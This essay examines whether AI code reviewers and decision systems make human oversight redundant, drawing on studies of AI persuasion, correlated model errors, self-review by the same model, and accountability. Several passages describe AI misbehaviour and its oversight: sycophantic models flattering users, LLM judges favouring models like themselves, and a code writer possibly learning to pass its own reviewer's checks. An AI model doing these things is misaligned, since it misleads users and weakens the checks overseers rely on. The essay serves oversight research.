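The last row suggests that the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to about 50 words and a human pace, its lead disappeared. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

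Hackenburg and colleagues include people who audit AI systems among those a misaligned AI could try to persuade. But their participants gave opinions on politics rather than checking work that was right or wrong, and the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a code critic has no such instruction. Participants may also have changed their minds because they learned something true, which isn't a fault in their judgement.

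Even so, a critic has the same advantage in speed and volume. It can write 300 plausible words on why the refund retries are safe before the shop's developer has reread the first file. Knowing the subject may help her a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But this compares AI with human persuaders, so it doesn't show how well knowledge protects people against persuasion itself. Shorter comments might help too, although the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater when it had to be brief.

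### The mistakes that two checkers share

How much a human reviewer adds to an AI assistant depends on whether they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose there are 100 faulty code changes and the assistant misses 20 of them. Two reviewers would each catch 60 of the 100 if they worked alone. The first reviewer's mistakes are independent of the assistant's, so she would catch 12 of the 20 it misses. The second tends to overlook the same faults as the assistant and would catch only 3 of the 20.

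| Faults caught | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 80 that the assistant catches | 48 | 57 |
| Among the 20 that the assistant misses | 12 | 3 |
| Total without the assistant | 60 | 60 |
| Faults left when reviewer and assistant work together | 8 | 17 |

If a share $m$ of $N$ faults gets past the assistant, and a reviewer catches a share $c$ of those, the number left is

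$$N \times m \times (1 - c)$$

The reviewer's overall score doesn't appear in this formula. These two reviewers would get the same mark on an exam with the AI switched off, such as Lin and colleagues propose, yet the first removes 12 of the faults that the assistant leaves behind and the second removes only 3. The second reviewer's skill is nearly redundant, but only because it catches so few of the faults the assistant misses, and 17 still get through.

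A reviewer can end up in the second column because she finds the same things difficult as the assistant does, or because she reads the assistant's verdict first. The second happened to raters in the study by Shi and colleagues, who corrected fewer of the model's errors after seeing candidate answers. Being influenced by the assistant therefore causes some of the same harm as sharing its blind spots.

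A company might decide to use a second AI system instead of a person. The formula still applies, so the second system has to catch what the first one misses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes. This is harder than counting how often two models agree, because accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on

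$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of them. An older measure, which Goel and colleagues build on, therefore counts only agreement beyond chance. If the two models in fact match on 91% of questions, the score is

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.5$$

which is halfway between unrelated mistakes and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined this by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and by taking account of how much probability each model gives to each answer.

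They then had nine models judge whether other models' written answers to exam questions were correct, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though the two had scored 41% and 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The two formats aren't strictly comparable, but the judge evidently accepted many wrong answers and was more lenient toward the model from its own family.

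Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They studied models from 2024 and earlier, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, a second AI check catches fewer mistakes than its accuracy suggests. Suppose two models each make 20 mistakes and share 6. The second can catch 14 of the first one's mistakes. If two better models each make 5 mistakes and share 4, the second can catch only one. The better pair still lets fewer mistakes through (4 instead of 6), but almost entirely because its first model makes fewer.

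In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's mistakes overlapped less with Sonnet's than Gemini's mistakes did, so people may be useful here even when they are less accurate than a second model.

### When the writer is also the reviewer

OpenAI's code review is an extreme case, because the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. The review can still catch mistakes, just as people do when they reread their own essays. The model also has an advantage when reviewing, because it needs to find only one flaw to reject a change, whereas it must get everything right to write a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer found many of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code.

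OpenAI expects its AI code writer and reviewer to improve together, but it watches for signs that the reviewer is losing its advantage or that the model is learning to write code that gets past its own checks. It says nobody has a clean way to measure this, so it compares the reviewer's performance on code from people and from Codex. Authors changed their code in response to 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on Codex-written ones. OpenAI considers these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight isn't becoming much weaker.

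These percentages include only the comments that the critic made. If the model makes a mistake when writing code and misses it when reviewing it, neither percentage changes. The test on known bugs has the same gap. Those bugs came from comments that an earlier version of the critic had made and people had confirmed, so they could not include a bug that every version misses. The lower detection rate on Codex's code might be a sign of shared blind spots, but Codex's bugs may also be harder to find.

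To look for shared blind spots, OpenAI would need bugs found in some other way, such as through failures in live systems, or bugs that people planted without the critic's help. It does report one result of this kind, that fewer approved changes have later needed a bug fix. But it gives no figures, and other improvements at the company may have contributed.

Suppose Codex wrote the shop's refund code on the assumption that a late response from the bank means the payment failed. Codex may well repeat that assumption when it reviews the code. A developer who once had to apologise to a customer for a double refund probably won't.

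Danjou's *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee* describes how one software engineer works around this. He sends every change to several review agents and tells each to attack it from a different direction. He accepts that the agents share blind spots because they run on the same base model, so he also relies on automatic tests that he has written and read himself. He then takes a last look at the change, considering information the agents have no access to, such as the fact that a customer left because of an earlier version of the same feature.

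Other developers may be less careful. Trębacz said in her talk that OpenAI was already seeing people rely on the critic to verify code, and warned that they could take its approval to mean the code was safe.

### Who checks the assistant?

Suppose the shop's developer can no longer read code well enough to judge it, and depends on the critic. To find out whether the critic is reliable, she could test it on changes with known faults, but somebody has to know what the faults are. She could ask a second critic whether the first one is right, but then she would need a reason to trust the second, and the same is true of every further checker.

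In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates already asks whether someone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. For the developer, the series of checkers can end with a person who is able to judge the code, in which case the ability is still necessary but fewer people need it. It can also end with something anyone can see, such as a bank statement showing two refunds, or with a mechanical check, such as a test that simulates a late answer and counts the payments. Or it can end because everyone stops asking whether the last checker is reliable.

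So the regress proves that nobody has good reason to call an ability redundant unless they can find out about the tool's errors without relying on the tool. It doesn't prove that every reviewer must keep every ability.

### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing human experts to believe, if she has no opinions in the field or none that she trusts. He considers five kinds of evidence that she might use. A reviewer who has lost the ability to judge for herself could try each of them on an AI assistant.

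A novice listening to two experts argue won't understand much of what they say, but she may notice that one answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman accepts this as a sign of expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is more wary of speed and polish, because well-coached witnesses have both. The novice can't use speed and polish to judge an AI's expertise, because every assistant has them. Answering every objection is also weaker evidence when a system can produce hundreds of words of rebuttal in a second.

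She can count how many other experts agree. Goldman shows that this may be worthless. Let $H$ be the claim that a change is safe, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts each saying that it is. The weight of their combined testimony is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the first expert calls 90% of safe changes safe, but also 30% of faulty ones. The first fraction is then 3. If the novice initially thought the change was equally likely to be safe or faulty, she should now be 75% sure that it is safe. If the second expert's mistakes are just as frequent and unrelated to the first one's, the second fraction is also 3, the product is 9, and she should be 90% sure. But if the second expert agrees with the first 90% of the time, whether or not the change is safe,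 the second fraction is 1, and she should still be 75% sure.

Goldman calls such an expert a "non-discriminating reflector". His example is a guru's devoted followers, whose agreement adds nothing however many of them there are. Two experts don't have to be completely independent for their agreement to count, but the novice needs some reason to think the second would sometimes notice when the first is wrong. When a Codex reviewer approves a Codex writer's work, she has some reason to think this, because the reviewer catches many of the writer's mistakes, but she can't tell how much its approval adds.

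She can also look at credentials and at what other experts think of the two. For an AI system, that would mean benchmark scores and outside audits. Goldman notes that credentials rest in the end on agreement with the people who award them, so someone must still be able to judge the work. These judges must also be impartial. If an auditor uses one language model to grade another, the favouritism that Goel and colleagues measured becomes a problem.

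Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Most of the published evidence about OpenAI's critic comes from OpenAI, which sells it. That doesn't make the evidence false, and OpenAI itself reports several of the weaknesses described here. Goldman adds that a bias running through a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see. Shared training data could produce a similar bias among AI models.

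Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who repeatedly sees an astronomer's predictions come true can conclude that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see whether the engineer's repair worked.

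A track record can show how reliable an AI assistant is too, but only where mistakes eventually become visible. A double refund shows up in the shop's accounts, but a security hole may go unnoticed until someone uses it. The record must also be long enough to reveal rare failures. After 1,000 reviews without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). And a record is no guide to a new version of the assistant or a new kind of work.

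A good record can also mislead if the AI handled easier cases than people did. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an automated review system at Meta put more than 331,000 code changes into use, and that these led to incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people had reviewed. But the system takes risk into account, so it may well have handled the safer changes and left the others to people. That could produce a large gap even if the system was no better than people at reviewing.

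A reviewer is also worse off than Goldman's novice in one respect, because the novice knows from the experts' disagreement that there is a question to settle. When the coding agent and the critic both rate the code as safe, nothing prompts the developer to ask whether it is. Some philosophers doubt that even the novice has much hope of working out which expert to trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem.

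### Relying on things that hardly anyone checks

This may seem to demand too much, since people constantly rely on things they can't check. Very few developers could check the output of a compiler, the program that turns their code into instructions for a processor, and no one thinks worse of their software for it. Patients can't check their surgeons either. The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts blind, but Goldman replies that a patient can have good reasons to think the surgeon has good reasons.

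A compiler, however, has most of the properties that make a calculator safe. It gives the same output for the same input, it doesn't produce arguments for that output, and its faults are unrelated to the developer's mistakes. It also has many users, and when a correct program misbehaves, some of them will trace the fault to the compiler and report it. An AI critic may have as many users, but when it misses a bug, the result looks like a bug in the program, so people fix the program and may never record that the critic missed it.

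Surgeons resemble AI systems more closely, because they learn from the same textbooks as one another and can share mistakes. Goldman thinks it is extremely common for experts in one field to have been influenced by the same people. But a hospital has other surgeons, nurses and pathologists who can notice when something goes wrong, and one surgeon's mistaken habit affects only her own patients. By October 2025, OpenAI's critic was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company, and any blind spot it has would apply to all of them.

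Danjou points out that human reviewers aren't reliable either. Two good reviewers often disagree about the same change, and nobody has properly measured how much human review catches. He therefore expects his agents only to match a good human reviewer on average. He has released a program in Rust, a programming language he can't write. His standard is fair for deciding whether to use an AI critic, but it isn't enough to decide whether he also needs a human reviewer, because that depends on which of the critic's misses a person would catch.

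Automated tests can replace much of the need to understand code. Someone who can't follow the refund code can still follow a test that checks that a customer gets one payment when the bank responds late. But she has to understand the test, and someone has to think of testing for a late response. Danjou considers a generated test that nobody understands worse than no test, and he doesn't trust an agent's code just because it passes tests that the agent wrote.

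A more radical reply is that the question is badly put, because the person and the AI should count as one system. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that safety can't come from people controlling AI from outside when the AI already shapes what they notice and how they reason. They want designers to make the person and the AI work well together, each doing what the other can't. Their position paper doesn't imply that human abilities are redundant, since it leaves goals, values and the interpretation of context to people. It also warns that handing over judgement without any structure leads to deskilling and automation bias.

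The test for redundancy compares two people who have the same tool, so it judges each person and their tool as a unit. This makes sense for measuring how well the pair performs, but less sense when the person is supposed to check something related to the tool. If the Codex critic is part of the developer's mind, and Codex also wrote the code, then she is partly reviewing her own work. She needs enough distance from the critic to doubt it.

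The developer also needs to know which of her beliefs came from the critic. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss what psychologists call *source monitoring*, which is how people remember and assess where they got information. If the company discovers that last month's version of the critic misread the bank's documentation, she has to work out what she believes only because of that critic, without a record like the notebook Otto's twin could look through.

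### When a capacity really is redundant

An AI system can make a human capacity redundant, but several things have to be true at once:

- People can learn about the system's errors without relying on the system, for instance from customers, from tests they understand, or from colleagues who still have the capacity.
- They learn about the errors before these have done more damage than anyone is prepared to accept.
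- The evidence that the system is accurate concerns its current version and the kind of work it now does.
- A reviewer who has the capacity, and who judges before seeing the system's verdict, would catch hardly any of the errors that it makes.
- If the system stops working, its users notice, and they can either wait or pass the work to someone else.

The shop's developer probably doesn't need to remember what the bank's documentation says. An assistant can quote the passage, she can open the page to confirm the quotation, and if the assistant is offline, she can search for the passage herself. But she still needs to consider what might be missing, because the assistant could leave out a second passage that changes the meaning of the first.

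Noticing that a late answer could lead to a second payment is different. If Codex both wrote and reviewed the code, the review may look the same whether or not the code is safe, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer with two refunds. A small shop might find the error in its accounts within a week, get most of the money back and accept the loss. A hospital couldn't accept its software giving a patient the same dose of a drug twice.

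## Must people set the standard and make the final decision?

If the shop's AI critic never missed another double refund, flagged every change that broke the shop's rules and no others, and the accounts confirmed this every month, the developer's skill at reading code would add nothing to the results. Many people would still want a human involved. Some say that the critic's rules must come from people. Others say that certain decisions are legitimate only if an accountable person makes them, or that somebody must be able to bear responsibility when things go wrong. These separate claims require different human abilities.

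### People as the source of values

Even a perfect critic needs a standard to apply. Suppose the shop asks the bank to refund £50 and the bank, which can't recognise repeated requests, stops answering. Past records suggest a 20% chance that the refund went through. If the program asks again at once, the shop loses £10 on average (20% of £50). If it waits a week for the bank's statement, there is an 80% chance that the customer spends the week without her money. The critic can supply both percentages, but whether sparing customers the wait is worth £10 depends on what the shop and its customers care about.

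The LessWrong post *Human-AI Complementarity* relies on this argument when it treats people as more accurate about human values by definition, and Gutoreva and colleagues also leave goals and values to people. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks which people these should be, using a framework from economics that describes what can go wrong when one party delegates work to another. An AI system may serve the company that uses it while harming the people it affects. For instance, predictive policing software forecasts crime from past arrests, and the communities it affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Institutions have to keep answering this question because nobody can specify an objective completely.

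However, people can be the source of values without reviewing anything. A patient's interests set the standard for her operation while she is unconscious, and a vet acts on the interests of a dog that can't describe them. Some harms, such as the pain of a burn, don't depend on what anyone thinks about them. But whether a career or a tax is good depends partly on what the people concerned think after considering it, so they have to be able to form and revise their own views on such matters.

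Even if a good enough AI system could predict what people would conclude, some people would still have to think the matter through to test the prediction directly. The ability to do so would therefore remain necessary, although fewer people might need to use it on any one question.

### What written principles leave to people

Developers can already train a model with far fewer individual human value judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmfulness with 16 written principles. Their model answered requests for harmful content, criticised its answers against one of the principles and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the new versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers used 182,831 of these comparisons in place of human ratings. People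 still supplied 135,296 comparisons of how helpful the answers were.

People had to write the principles, and Bai and colleagues acknowledged choosing them in a fairly ad hoc way. If the model used all 16 principles equally often, each one shaped about 11,400 comparisons. A badly worded principle can therefore skew thousands of comparisons, while a rater's careless mistake affects only one.

People also had to notice when the model satisfied a principle in a way its writers had not intended. With too much of this training, the model became harsh towards users or added the same reassuring phrases to most of its replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers. The earlier wording had not identified such answers as a fault, so people had to recognise the problem and decide what they wanted instead.

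Principles can also conflict. A shop might reasonably have the rules "never pay a refund twice" and "never keep a customer waiting", but if the bank stops responding before it confirms a refund, the shop must either risk paying twice or make the customer wait. A model can apply either rule, or weigh them against each other if somebody supplies the weights. If the model chose the weights itself, the shop would be adopting a policy that nobody there had considered.

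People also disagree about what the principles should be. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The resulting list shared only about half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. A vote can settle such differences, but the organisers still have to decide whom to ask and how much support a principle needs.

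AI feedback therefore makes it much less important for people to have the patience to rate thousands of answers, but they still need to be able to say what they want and recognise when they haven't got it.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Treating people as the source of values is harder if their preferences change with how they are asked. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) examines one such case in hiring, the attraction effect. Suppose a recruiter is torn between a candidate with more experience and another with better test results. She then reads about a third, who has the same test results as the first and even more experience, but has already taken another job. Although she can't hire the third candidate, she becomes more likely to choose the first.

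Researchers have found the attraction effect in human recruiters, and Valkanova notes that it implies people don't have stable preferences. Language models show the effect too, so replacing a recruiter with a model wouldn't remove it.

The recruiter would probably agree that a candidate she can't hire shouldn't affect her choice. If someone pointed out the effect, she could reconsider. This is a reason to base the standard on what people think after seeing a question in several forms, rather than on their first answer. An assistant could help by varying the order of the options or leaving some out.

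But an assistant can also influence the view it is helping someone form. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger, some after talking to an AI model. In all 30 kinds of task, the ordinary model was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical, and its advice leaned towards what the person was already inclined to do. Someone who consults such a model about her values may therefore keep her first view and gain better arguments for it.

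It is less clear how often this changes what people do. In a trial with 2,302 people in Britain, 75% of those who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about personal matters such as their health later said they had followed its advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made similar real donations whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody, although they considered AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. They also considered the AI advisers more sycophantic.

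These results can both be true, because the British trial relied on what people reported and the other measured what they gave. People also often ask for personal advice because they haven't made up their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to persuade people to donate, it was very effective. Someone who sets a standard with an assistant's help therefore needs to be able to disagree with the assistant. If it drafts her values and she only confirms them, she may add nothing of her own.

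### Does a person have to make the decision?

Suppose a program could correctly predict every jury's verdict. Many people would still object to sending a defendant to prison on the basis of its prediction. They believe that she is entitled to have other people hear her case, judge it and answer for their judgement. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues more broadly that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand and take part in the procedures used to make them. A government that relies on opaque algorithms might therefore make better decisions and still lose legitimacy.

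European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Where it permits them, the person often has a right to request human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 14 of the AI Act adds the duties of human oversight described earlier. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, but doubts that having a person review the output is enough to keep accountability intact.

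Human involvement can make a decision legitimate only if the official understands what is at stake for the person concerned, reaches a view for reasons she could explain, and is free to refuse. An official who has two minutes for each case, or who must justify herself to her manager whenever she disagrees with the AI system but never when she agrees, may meet none of these conditions in practice.

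The argument also doesn't apply to every decision. People accept lotteries for school places, although nobody chooses which child wins. They accept fines from speed cameras more readily if they can appeal. These outcomes are legitimate because people with authority chose the procedure, those affected can find out how it works, and someone will hear a complaint. A perfect critic's decisions at the online shop could be legitimate in the same way if the owner had decided to rely on it and customers could dispute them.

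### When human oversight protects the system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Second, because policymakers assume that they can, the requirement makes faulty or controversial algorithms look safe enough to adopt. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the front-line worker who was meant to catch the mistake.

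The second flaw depends on the first, so evidence that officials do catch the errors would weaken Green's case. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested how people use such advice in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

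In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, with 904 people, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

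The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, training might have a similar effect, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants.

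*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, cites this research as an example of automation bias, but none of the three experiments found any. The second experiment points to a different problem, which is that a person can make a fair system unfair without deferring to it, by following its good advice only when that advice suits her prejudices.

A later study tested whether people correct an unfair AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from a fair system and others from one that discriminated. Both groups followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they weren't approving everything, but they rejected discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice.

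The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not nationality bias. In this experiment, the system's design affected discrimination, and giving a person the final say didn't make up for a bad design. In the Commission's account of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated language models that favoured candidates of particular races. They followed the models' recommendations up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people selected candidates from the different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

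That comparison matters because a biased outcome doesn't show that AI made people more biased. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* that nobody had yet demonstrated such an increase over people's existing bias. But participants who know researchers will see their choices may be fairer than employers. In a field experiment Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, before employers had language models, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names.

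Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public would then review this case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. People would still decide, but mostly about whether to use the system rather than whether each output is right. They would need to understand evidence about many cases at once, say how much harm they are willing to accept, and have the power to refuse. Whether the public would do this better than front-line officials review individual cases is also an empirical question.

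### Who can answer for a mistake?

If the perfect critic's first mistake lost a customer money, she would want someone to answer for it. An AI system can produce an apology, but it has no money to repay her and no job to lose. Andreas Matthias (2004) described a *responsibility gap* that can arise with machines that learn. Their makers can't fully predict what the machines will do, so it may be unfair to blame anyone for the result.

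Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* argues that responsibility for how an AI system behaves stays with the people who build it and "cannot be delegated to or shared with models". *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* gives final responsibility to the user, as an airline gives it to the captain. It concedes that human oversight doesn't always improve outcomes and that machines may diagnose more accurately, but argues for a clear hierarchy so that everyone knows who is accountable.

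Both accounts exclude AI systems from responsibility, but under one the shop's customer would hold the company that built the critic responsible, and under the other the developer who used it. Neither shows that a person must approve every change, because a company can take responsibility for a system that runs without approvals.

What a person needs to bear responsibility depends on what the customer is owed. If she is owed only money, the shop can repay her without anyone understanding the code, and the law can make a company pay whether or not it was at fault. If she wants to know what happened and be confident that it won't happen again, somebody has to be able to find the cause. Blaming a particular person is harder to justify because, as Sterz and colleagues argue, people are morally responsible only if they could have known about the problem and done something about it.

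In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what happens when people ignore that condition. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of a control room light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

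Communications of the ACM cites Elish on this danger and recommends designs that keep users engaged and let them control how closely they oversee the system. This would help if the controls gave users enough information to act on. Otherwise, a rule that the human is always responsible would create the problem Elish describes.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", but Green notes that the phrase is vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to make it precise. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person controls her action if it comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. They extend this theory to machines with two conditions.

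The *tracking* condition requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The shop's refund program meets this condition if it stops sending requests when there is a serious risk of paying twice, because the owner would have reason to want that. No one has to watch it while it runs. A program can also fail the condition even if someone presses a button before each payment.

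Under the *tracing* condition, it must be possible to trace an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do and how it might affect the world, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

If the developer can't read code and approves whatever the critic approves, she would approve a change that pays twice as readily as a safe one whenever the critic missed the error. Her approval wouldn't help the system tell safe changes from unsafe ones. The professionals in the European study had a similar problem, even though they often disagreed with the AI. They went against fair and discriminatory advice equally often, so their decisions didn't depend on whether the advice was fair.

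The shop as a whole could still meet the tracking condition if the critic was good enough, but tracing depends on what the developer knows. Even if she can't judge the code, she may know that the critic misses about one dangerous change in ten, what a double refund costs and how quickly the shop would notice. If she is also free to reject the critic or limit what it handles, she can responsibly decide to rely on it. A patient consents to surgery in much the same way, understanding the risks and free to refuse.

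If the developer doesn't know these things, the outcome can't be traced to her in the required sense, even though her name is on the approval. It might still be traced to the manager who chose the critic or an engineer who tested it. So a person who can't evaluate a decision can satisfy the tracing condition if she understands the risk of relying on the system, and a company can satisfy it without her if someone else understands that risk.

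But the necessary knowledge may be spread across several people. The engineer at the AI company knows which bugs the critic tends to miss, but has never heard of the shop's bank. The owner knows what a double refund would do to the business, but not that the latest version of the critic has become worse at noticing repeated payments. The developer knows how the bank works and assumes the other two have dealt with the rest. Each could explain part of what happened to the customer, but nobody knew enough to understand the risk before the program ran.
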